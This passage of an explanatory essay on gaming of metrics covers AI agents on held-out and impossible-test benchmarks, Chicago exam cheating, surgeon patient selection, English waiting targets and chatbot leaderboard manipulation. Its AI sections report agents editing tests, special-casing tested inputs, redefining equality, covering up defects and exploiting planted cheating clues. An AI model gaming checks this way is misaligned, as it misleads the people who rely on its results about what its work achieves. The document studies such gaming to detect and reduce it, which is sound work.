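| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

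GPT-5.5 passed with a program that had a separate path for the leaked modulus. Without the leak, it tuned its program to the visible modulus and failed. Gallego concludes that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. But the other two models, which had not written a special path for the leaked modulus, failed with the leak and passed without it, so the overall rate stayed flat. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain GPT-5.5's decline as well as the other models' improvements.

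The evidence that the leak caused the special paths is stronger, because those paths contained the leaked values, and the more obscure values never appeared in programs whose specifications didn't mention them. The first set of runs had also produced four programs with such paths, three from the same pairs of task and model. Disclosure clearly changed how the models wrote their programs, but it is much less certain how often it made a program pass that would otherwise have failed.

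Removing the leak also didn't guarantee that the held-out setting stayed secret. On a third task, GPT-5.5 wrote a code path for it even though the specification no longer mentioned it. The setting was a hash width of 32 bytes, a common standard that the model could easily have guessed. The program was fast at every width, so this did no harm. Gallego recommends holding out something that a model can't look up, such as an unusual input size or a different distribution of data. Two of his held-out sizes, 192 and 1,536, caught programs tuned to powers of two.

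The study is small, and Gallego is its only author. He used one type of chip and ran nearly every pair of task and model only once. When he repeated three of the runs, one produced a program with almost the same slowdown on the held-out configuration but through a different trick, and another no longer beat the original program. An AI auditor, Claude Fable 5, graded the failures, and Gallego reviewed the grades. A second AI auditor, which hadn't seen the first one's grades, gave the same grade in 15 of 21 cases. The grades matter because it's impossible to tell from the held-out score alone whether a failure came from gaming or a hardware limit.

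### Tests that no honest program can pass

Another way to recognise gaming is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed their tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the program has to count certain integers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the AI agents to follow the instructions, not to modify the tests, and to stop and report any flawed test. An agent that can see the tests and still passes them has almost certainly gamed them.

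The agents did this often on the harder set of 349 repair jobs in real software projects. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On a set of self-contained puzzles, with one wrong value in each, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote special cases for the tested inputs, counted calls to a function so that it would return a different answer the second time, or redefined equality so that a comparison would always succeed.

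In the main experiment, agents could read and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues also tried hiding the tests and making them read-only. Hiding them brought the pass rate close to zero, almost inevitably, because an agent that can't see that a test requires a 3 has no reason to return one. The result therefore shows that the agents lost the opportunity to cheat, but it is little evidence of whether they would have taken it. Most of the few remaining passes seem to have come from programs written to cope with unexpected tests, so a pass in this condition no longer implies gaming.

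Hiding the tests also made agents do worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of this drop in performance but allowed more gaming, because an agent that can read a test can still write a special case for it. Read-only tests worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but less well against OpenAI's models, which used a wider range of methods.

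Some changes that left the tests visible had effects almost as large as hiding them. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loosely worded prompt and in 1% under the strictest one, which told it to stop if it found a flawed test. For o3, another OpenAI model, the strictest prompt reduced cheating from over 85% to 33%. On the repair jobs, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could end the task by asking for human help, but this option reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less.

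The successful instructions in *ImpossibleBench* gave the agent something else to do, such as reporting the flawed test, while Gallego's specification only prohibited one way of writing the program. This difference may explain why his models followed the specification's wording and still tuned their programs to the visible configurations. His models also couldn't opt out of competing on score, because the system kept whichever version scored higher.

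Newer agents still cheat on the impossible tasks. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reran them on several Claude models and classified 5,980 sessions in which the agent cheated. Opus 4.8 modified the tests at a rate of 21% in one condition and 68% in another, so making tests read-only would block far more of its cheating in the second condition. In a related experiment, Sonnet 4.6 covered up 11% of software defects when it had no memory of earlier sessions, but 99% after fifteen harmless sessions.

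Tests may also be harder to hide from more capable agents. *CheatBench* (2026) gives agents tasks with planted clues that they could use to cheat. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of the clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on a larger share of those they found. The comparison covers only 69 examples from four kinds of task, but it suggests that if an evaluator hides a test in the same place each year, newer agents may find more of it.

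### Whether hiding the rule backfired

The three main experiments differ in how well they isolate the effect of disclosing the rule. The experiment in Kenya had to rely on random assignment, because a person who has seen a rule can't forget it. Gallego and Zhong's group could each give the same model the same task under each condition, provided the model kept no memory of the earlier attempt. This removes differences between agents, but results can still vary by chance from run to run, which matters most in Gallego's experiment, with its nine pairs.

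Ghalme and colleagues had predicted that hiding a rule can make an evaluator less accurate, because agents act on mistaken guesses about it. The Kenyan participants did guess badly when the rule was hidden. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when it was published. But these mistakes did little harm. The robust rule, which the researchers had designed for people who knew it, was no less accurate when hidden than in the control weeks.

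This doesn't refute the theory, because the Kenyan payments rose smoothly with the score, so a slightly wrong guess changed the payment only slightly. In the simulations of Ghalme and colleagues, an applicant who fell just short of the cut-off lost the whole loan. A lender that accepts or refuses applicants is closer to the simulations, even if it collects the same data as the Kenyan app.

*ImpossibleBench* comes closer to showing that secrecy can backfire, since hiding the tests lowered scores on the solvable tasks. The agents may have written worse programs because they needed the tests to find their own mistakes. They may instead have written equally good programs that missed some detail found only in the tests. Or some of the passes with visible tests may have come from cheating. When the researchers read a sample of the solvable runs that an AI monitor had flagged, most did involve cheating.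 Without an independent check of the programs, we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the lower scores.

None of the experiments varied the stakes and disclosure together, so they can't test whether publishing a rule does more harm when agents have more to gain. They also gave agents little time to work out a hidden rule. Each challenge in Kenya lasted less than a week, and the researchers deliberately limited what participants could learn from earlier ones. Real applicants can take longer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a swindler who studied a phone lender's decisions for several months, using 30 SIM cards to create test data. After working out the rule, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

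## Evidence from schools, hospitals and other public services

Schools and hospitals have worked under published measures for years, with jobs and reputations at stake, so their records cover conditions that short experiments with small payments cannot. But nobody assigned the rules at random. If test scores rise after a reform, the children may have learned more, teachers may have altered the children's answers, or something unrelated may have happened that year. A few studies use methods that can distinguish between these explanations.

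### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Every May, pupils in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice exam in reading and maths. Afterwards, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

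Jacob and Levitt never saw the sheets themselves. They had a record of every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, and they looked for two signs of cheating. One was a gain that later vanished. If a teacher corrects the answers, the class's scores jump, but the children know no more than before, so they usually gain little or fall back the next year. Let $r_t$ be the class's rank among all classes by this year's gain, from 0 to 1, and $r_{t+1}$ the rank of the same pupils' gain a year later. The measure is

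$$\text{SCORE} = r_t^2 + (1 - r_{t+1})^2$$

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets about 1.71. If a good teacher takes a class to the 95th percentile one year and the class makes an average gain the next, it gets about 1.15. A class in the middle both years gets 0.5.

The other sign was a strange pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same block of answers on many pupils' sheets. Jacob and Levitt calculated how unlikely each class's most unusual block of identical answers was, given the pupils' backgrounds and their scores in other years. They also looked for classes whose answers were too similar, or much more similar on some questions than on others, and for pupils who got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

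Strange answer patterns and large gains that later vanish can each appear by chance, but in honest classes the two are only weakly related. Jacob and Levitt measured this relationship among classes with unremarkable answers, used it to predict how many of the classes with the strangest answers would also have large, vanishing gains, and counted the excess as cheating. For example, if 5% of classes normally have such gains, about 50 of the 1,000 classes with the strangest answers should have them. If 250 do, about 200 classes probably cheated, although the method can't identify with certainty which ones.

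The estimate ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms, depending on the thresholds. It could be wrong if honest teaching sometimes produces both signs, as when a teacher spends months on fractions. But the questions on which students in suspected classes agreed most were no more likely to test a single skill than the questions on which students in other classes agreed most.

In spring 2002, the school system allowed a stronger check by letting Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows average gains since the previous spring, in the exam's standard units.

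| Classrooms | Reading, exam | Reading, retest | Maths, exam | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

In the classes suspected of gaming the exam, more than half of the reading gain disappeared within weeks. Classes with large gains and ordinary answer patterns kept nearly all of theirs, so the exam scores had reflected both gaming and improvement. The second group had only 17 classes in each subject, but the difference between the groups is large.

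The method misses many smaller cases. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer records to imitate cheating, they detected less than 60% of cases where a teacher corrected six consecutive answers for half the class. When the teacher corrected three answers for a quarter of the class, they detected 4%. They also left out cases where staff answered questions that pupils had left blank, which seemed to be common. The true share of classrooms with cheating is therefore probably higher than 5%.

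Before 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The city then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards began making low-scoring pupils in some grades repeat the year. In classes one standard deviation below average, one policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65, which are large increases given an overall rate of only 1.1%. Cheating did not change significantly in classes well above average, which were at little risk from either policy.

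This response came even though the city did not dismiss or reassign the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years. Teachers also cheated most for pupils somewhat below the national average, whom a few extra correct answers could lift above it.

Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that combined two grades, where the teacher would have had to correct two different papers. Jacob and Levitt think ordinary exam security could greatly reduce this cheating at low cost.

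Exam security would not stop a teacher from spending the year on the question types the exam favours, and a retest with the same kind of exam would confirm the resulting gains. Detecting such coaching requires a different test of the same subject, with no consequences attached to the results. If pupils gain 10 points on the exam that counts and 4 on the other, the remaining 6 may be score inflation, meaning a rise in scores without a matching rise in knowledge. This comparison is less clear-cut than the Chicago retest because the two tests may cover different topics and pupils may not try as hard when the result doesn't matter.

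### Heart surgeons who could choose their patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but only using what was in the records. Two patients may both be recorded as diabetic even though the surgeon can see that one is much sicker. By turning away the sicker patient, the surgeon can improve their published death rate without becoming any better at operating.

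Death rates among New York's bypass patients fell after publication, and several studies credited the report cards. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) object in *Is More Information Better?* that these studies looked only at patients whom surgeons had chosen to operate on. They instead followed about 1.77 million older Americans who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, nearly all such patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance. A hospital can't easily avoid these patients, because a heart attack is an emergency. Many are candidates for a bypass, and about 16% had one in 1994. Heart-attack patients as a group should benefit if report cards make surgery better, but not if surgeons only become choosier.

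The study then compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. If readmissions rise by 3 percentage points in the two states and by 1 point elsewhere, the estimated effect of the report cards is 2 points. This assumes that readmissions would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states without the report cards.

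Dranove and colleagues used patients' hospital spending in the previous year to measure how sick they had been before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending rose by 8.5% for heart-attack patients in the two states with report cards and by 9.4% elsewhere, so the sick population had changed in much the same way. Among bypass patients, it fell by 7.0% in the two states and hardly changed elsewhere, so surgeons in those states were operating on healthier people. In an earlier survey that the study cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

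Among sicker heart-attack patients, those who had already been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points and readmissions for another heart attack by about 0.4. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis; in another, the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Hospital spending rose by about 3% for the healthier patients and by 5–6% for the sicker ones.

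Dranove and colleagues also ran the comparison on bypass patients alone and found that deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point, much as the favourable studies had found. The published measure therefore improved even though the sicker people it was supposed to protect did worse.

The evidence that surgeons selected patients is firmer than the estimate of the harm. In the main analysis, sicker heart-attack patients had about as many bypasses as before, but the share who had an angioplasty, in which a doctor widens an artery with a balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. Even if every patient who missed an angioplasty had come back with heart failure, this would not account for the 2-point rise in readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became more cautious about invasive treatment in general, and they did find longer delays. When they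 compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the results were more consistent, with the sicker patients' rate of the two procedures falling by about 3 points and their rate of readmission for heart failure rising by about 1.5 points.

Only two states published report cards of this kind, so some other change in their hospitals could also be responsible. Allowing for a separate long-run trend in the two states reduced the rise in heart-failure readmissions to about 1.6 points.

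The report cards also had some benefits. Sicker heart-attack patients moved towards teaching hospitals, and the study uses teaching status as a rough sign of quality. Earlier work found that highly rated hospitals and doctors gained patients and that poorly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients. The data end within four years of the first New York report, so they could miss longer-term benefits. For example, weak surgeons might give up bypass operations while others improve.

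Much of the trouble may have arisen because the states reported deaths among people who had an operation, and surgeons decide who has one. California and Wisconsin instead reported deaths among people with an illness, which leaves doctors less room to select patients. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that doctors there shifted operations towards healthier patients, and heart failure among heart-attack patients fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. But those reports relied on cruder hospital records, and Dranove and colleagues had expected them to have little effect, so doctors may not have cared enough about them to game them.

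### Hospital waiting lists in England

In 2000, English patients were supposed to wait no more than 18 months for non-emergency hospital treatment. The government announced that it would lower this limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's performance, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet planning.

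Soviet planning illustrates three problems with targets. A ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's output, which gives a factory manager a reason not to produce too much. A threshold effect occurs when everyone moves towards the target, including those who used to do better. An output distortion occurs when managers neglect whatever the target leaves out, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model of the teacher with two subjects.

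Bevan and Hood argue that when a hospital reports that it has met a target, the government can't tell which of four things has happened. All may be well. The hospital may have met the target by neglecting other work. It may have hit the target and "missed the point", like the English family doctors who were supposed to see patients within 48 hours, many of whom would not book appointments further ahead. Or it may have missed the target and manipulated the data to hide it.

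Comparing England with Scotland is one way to separate these possibilities. The whole United Kingdom shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own. Scotland kept the same kind of tax-funded health service and set its own waiting limit, at first shorter than England's, but did not back it with close monitoring or sanctions. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that, relative to Scotland, the share of patients on English lists who had waited more than six months fell by around 20%, and the share who had waited more than a year fell by closer to 60%. The results varied between published and unpublished data, but every source showed a fall.

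Hospitals could improve their waiting-time figures without treating anyone. They could suspend a patient as unfit or unavailable, which stopped the official clock, or remove the patient from the list. One allegation in a 2006 court case was that senior managers had moved patients near the 18-month limit to a list that didn't count.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) therefore measured how long treated patients had waited between the decision to admit them and their admission. Suspending a patient would not shorten this interval. The average wait still fell by 13 days relative to Scotland. The wait at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeded, fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted about 11% more non-emergency patients. The reductions in waiting were real, although the data exclude people whom hospitals removed from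 the list and never treated.

Propper and colleagues then looked for gaming by comparing English hospitals. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting list that would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless treated. When this share rose by 1 percentage point, the hospital admitted about 0.8% more patients, suspended 1.9% more and removed 2.7% more.

These percentages make manipulation look larger than treatment, but hospitals admit far more people than they suspend or remove. Propper and colleagues estimate that a hospital at the 90th percentile of pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one at the 10th, removed about 180 more from the waiting list and suspended about 70 more. Some of those removals were probably justified, since a neglected list can include people who have died or had treatment elsewhere. Even if none were justified,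 the hospitals under heavy pressure also treated many more patients.

Hospitals could still have achieved this by neglecting other work. Propper and colleagues found no significant change in emergency admissions or in how long patients stayed. Waits at the short end of the range grew by about a day. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks fell relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy, so the targets may not be the cause.

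Reassuringly, deaths within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell in England by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 16%. Targets for non-emergency waits are unlikely to have caused this, and death rates within England were unrelated to the pressure a hospital was under. Something else was probably improving in English hospitals, and it could have shortened waits too. The obvious candidate is the government's increase in health spending at the time, but the estimated fall in waits became slightly larger when Propper and colleagues allowed for spending, staffing and patients' needs. Hospitals closer to missing the target admitted more patients, which is further evidence that the targets themselves shortened waits.

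Two of the Soviet problems seem to have been mild here, perhaps because of how the government set the limits. It announced the whole series of limits in advance, so doing well one year did not give a hospital a harder target the next. And a hospital that let patients wait just under 12 months would have had to cut those waits by about three months the next year, when the limit fell to nine. Propper and colleagues found no bunching of waits just below the limit. They also suggest that staff may have shared the goal, since most people in Britain agreed that waits were too long.

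The English record is good evidence that hospitals can game a published target and still shorten waits, but it is weaker evidence that no patients suffered. Propper and colleagues judged quality mainly by deaths among people who had been in hospital, which would not reveal the pain of someone suspended from the waiting list for months or removed from it by mistake.

### Separating publication from rewards

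Chicago is the case that comes closest to a change in stakes alone. Teachers knew what kind of exam their pupils would take both before and after 1996, but the consequences of a low score became much more serious, and cheating increased in the classes most at risk. So raising the stakes can increase gaming even when agents learn nothing new about the metric. Jacob and Levitt also did not find significantly more cheating in years when the city reused an old version of the exam, which some teachers had kept against the rules. But their method mainly detects altered answers, so it may have missed teachers who taught the old questions.

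New York and Pennsylvania published scores that affected reputations and business. Patients could see them, and many private insurers used such figures to decide which hospitals and doctors to include in their networks. Publishing an agent's score is therefore different from telling the agent how the metric works. A surgeon who already knows that the state counts deaths has much more reason to avoid a risky patient once newspapers can print the result.

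The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when they are public. It cites Dranove and colleagues, but their study compared detailed public report cards with weaker ones or none, so it did not isolate the effect of publication. To test the claim, a state would have to give some surgeons their scores privately and publish the scores of others.

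As part of one policy, England lowered its waiting-time limit year by year, published results for each hospital and threatened managers' jobs. Scotland's limit was no higher than England's in the years studied, but Scotland published no results for individual hospitals and made no comparable threats. Propper and colleagues say that they tested closely monitored targets with sanctions, not targets alone. Hospitals might have responded just as strongly to private scores backed by the same threats, or to publication without them. The authorities didn't hide the metric from the people judged by it in any of these cases, so the records can't show whether secrecy would have reduced the gaming.

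Publishing a method for detecting gaming can also help people evade it. The Chicago method works best when a teacher fills in the same block of answers on many sheets. A teacher who had read about it could scatter the corrections instead. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations with six corrected answers for half the class, scattering them cut the chance of detection from more than half to about a third.

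## AI developers competing on public leaderboards

An AI developer can build many versions of a model, test them all and publish only the best score, whereas a hospital has one set of results to publish. Developers have good reason to be selective because customers, investors and journalists use public leaderboards to decide which models are best.

Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential public leaderboards, opened in 2023 and has since been renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The goal is to learn which models serve people best in ordinary use, and the metric is a rating that the site calculates from the votes. The operator publishes its method, but developers can't know exactly what the next visitor will ask.

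### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a poor metric, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that it beats model $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into points:

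$$\text{score}_i = 1000 + 400 \log_{10} \theta_i$$

Ignoring ties, a model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, and one rated 10 points above should win 51.4%. Luck also affects the rating. For a model that faces equally strong opponents, the standard error after $n$ votes is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided that a chain of shared opponents connects them and conditions stay the same, but conditions on the site have changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of questions in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. It also reports that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the operator's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its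 rating from older questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order, so a model can gain or lose places even if no developer games the leaderboard.

### Publishing the best of many tries

Singh and colleagues mainly object to private testing, which let a developer see how its variants scored before choosing which one to release. The site did not publish the scores of the others. Most of the team works at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. From January to March 2025, the team entered thousands of contests on the site and prompted the anonymous models to name their makers. The answers suggested that 27 unreleased variants came from Meta and 10 from Google, but these counts are approximate because they depend on the models naming their makers correctly.

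Suppose a developer tests $N$ equally good variants. Their measured scores differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, and the best of them will exceed the true score by roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the formula gives a gain of about 18 points. This is a slight overestimate, as the exact average is about 14. If the variants also differ in true strength, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$ replaces $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ and the gain can be much larger.

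The paper's best-known figure, from its summary of findings, is that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points. The fuller description of the same simulation gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. The two figures can't both be right, because testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain. By the formula, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 47 points to produce the first figure and about 20 points to produce the second. The researchers assumed these spreads and did not measure them.

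LMArena, the leaderboard's operator, makes the same objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, calling the simulation's variance "arbitrarily chosen". It estimates the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this to disappear as new visitors vote.

The two sides are largely measuring different things. LMArena's 11 points are close to the 14 that luck alone would produce among identical variants, while the simulation also includes real differences in how much voters like each variant. If a developer tests 20 variants with 3,000 votes each, and their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best measured score will be about 39 points above the average variant. Fewer than 4 of those points are luck, and the other 35 or so would remain after any number of new votes.

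LMArena regards this second kind of gain as a benefit, because testing helps developers find the model people prefer. In an earlier statement quoted by The Decoder, it called this "a positive thing". That is reasonable if the site's voters want what other users want. If they also reward something less useful, such as a chatty style, choosing among variants by their votes will favour that style. Testing several variants also gives a developer an advantage over any that submits only one. LMArena says that every developer may test as many variants as the site can handle, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories, and suspect that only some developers knew about the option.

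They also tried the practice themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operator that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error of about 20 points each. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores can pass four competitors by luck. The 38-point gap between the different versions probably reflects more than luck, but its true size is very uncertain because the margins were 18 to 29 points.

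New votes reduce the effect of luck on a variant's rating, but only gradually if the site keeps counting the old ones. If luck in the first 3,000 votes raised the rating by 14 points and the variant receives another 3,000 votes after its release, the combined rating is still about 7 points too high.

### When the ranked model is not the released one

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* says users were confused because the model they tried didn't seem that good. A possible explanation was that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which the public could not use. Chatbot Arena's operator confirmed that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing, as it had many other developers.

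Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (quoted in Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026). This is an unusually direct admission, though the quoted remark doesn't establish how much this raised each score.

LMArena's argument about new votes doesn't help if the site is rating a different model from the one on sale, because more votes only make the wrong model's rating more precise. To rate the model on sale, the site has to test the public version.

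Arena's policy (2026) now requires a developer that launches a model on the site before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test and publishes the score, so the developer can't withdraw the model after poor early results. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

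LMArena has also tightened its rule on scores that may owe something to luck. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it planned to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By April 2026, its policy treated the score of every model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. But developers may still test many unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want, so the public still can't tell from a rating how many attempts produced it. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

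### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many variants a developer could have tested in secret before its published lead stopped being convincing. This offers a way to judge the lead without knowing how many the developer actually tested.

How much a developer gains by testing many variants and reporting only the best score depends on how alike the variants are. If a developer tests 27 near-copies that all miss the same questions, the best will score hardly better than the rest. If the 27 scores vary independently, the developer has 27 chances of a high score by luck. Real variants fall in between, and under Yang and Chen's illustrative assumptions, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. A single model needs a lead of about 1.64 standard errors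 to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The best of 5 independent variants needs about 2.3, and the best of 19 about 2.8.

Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average accuracy on six fixed benchmarks. They compared each model with the one ranked just below it. In 391 of 394 cases, the lead was too small to rule out chance, even if the developer had tested nothing in secret. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Among the three exceptions, the third-placed model's lead was no longer statistically significant if its developer had tried as few as three variants. The top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors remained significant only if the hidden variants' scores were strongly correlated, with a correlation of at least 0.69 in the simplest version of the analysis and 0.85 in a stricter one. On a later edition of the leaderboard, a lead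 of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every adjustment they reported.

That correlation is easy to overestimate. In one family of five variants, it was 0.90 across all the questions pooled but only 0.46 for the average score that determined the ranking. The pooled figure mostly reflected a large knowledge test on which the variants gave nearly the same answers. A small maths test, on which the variants differed more, supplied only 8.6% of the questions but 91% of the random variation in the average. An auditor who used the pooled figure would underestimate how much a developer could gain by choosing the best variant.

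None of this is evidence of cheating, and some of the small leads may be real. But when neighbouring models are this close, a developer can move up a place with very little luck. A leaderboard that grouped statistically tied models instead of giving exact ranks would give developers less reason to chase small gains.

### Training on the test

Choosing among variants can only exploit differences that already exist between them. A developer can also create new differences by training on the test's questions or similar ones.

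Some developers can partly anticipate the questions on Chatbot Arena, despite its constant supply of new ones. A developer that runs its models on its own servers receives every question the site sends to them, and testing more variants brings in more questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had received about 19% and 20% of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received less than 30%. Of the questions visitors asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word the next month, so the developers with the most data have already seen part of the next test.

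To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site on which an AI judge replaces human voters, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Share of training data from the site | Wins against a Llama model on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
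|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from Chatbot Arena, since it has a fixed set of questions and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. But that correlation may weaken once developers train for the test, as Goodhart's law suggests, so the gain on the live site could be smaller than the gain on ArenaHard.

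It is also unclear whether the gain came from gaming the leaderboard. The flat MMLU results suggest that the models did not become more knowledgeable. But people who ask a chatbot for help rarely want multiple-choice answers, and a model that has practised on real requests may well serve them better. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test the three copies on new questions from a different group of users.

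Secrecy protects a test only if it applies to every competitor. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI and Epoch AI did not disclose the arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model, whose results on the test it advertised as groundbreaking. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft treat this as a case of gaming, but it is better evidence that OpenAI had an opportunity to game the test than that it did so.

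### How many datasets it takes to reach first place

Many leaderboards combine results from dozens of datasets, so a developer may have to train on several of them to come first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many. The paper treats each dataset as a voter that ranks the models, and training on a dataset as bribing that voter to rank the developer's model first. It assumes that the bribe always works and changes nothing else.

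A model's rank depends on how the leaderboard combines results across datasets. It can use each model's average or median score. It can also use mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each dataset, averaged over all datasets. Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it does better on more of the datasets.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated the number for every model on two leaderboards, and mean win rate was the hardest rule to exploit on both. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks, the median model would have to train on 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the average score, and 12 under either the median score or pairwise majority. On MMLU as run by HELM, a widely used evaluation project, with 22 models and 57 subjects, the median was 44.5 subjects under mean win rate and 16 under the average score.

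Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average score on 24 tasks. The leader averages 75%, and a challenger scores 50% on every task. If training on a task raises the challenger's score there to 100%, it can draw level by training on 12 tasks. Now suppose the benchmark ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. The size of each win no longer matters. If the leader's mean win rate is 95% and the challenger beats 50% of the other models on every task, coming first on a task raises the challenger's win rate there only to 100%, so it has to train on 22 tasks to overtake the leader.

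These medians make the leaderboards look safer than they are. The median model on a list of 4,507 is far from the top, while the developers with the strongest reason to cheat are probably already near it and need fewer datasets. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of datasets needed is NP-hard under mean win rate. This offers little protection in practice, because good approximations exist and the problem involves only a few dozen datasets.

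A preference leaderboard ranks models by people's votes, which someone can try to corrupt directly. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which users worked out which model had written an anonymous answer and voted accordingly, at low cost. The leaderboard's operator uses bot detection, voting limits and checks for malicious users. Singh and colleagues did not investigate how common such vote rigging is, and say this would be hard without the complete voting records.

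### Telling luck, coaching and improvement apart

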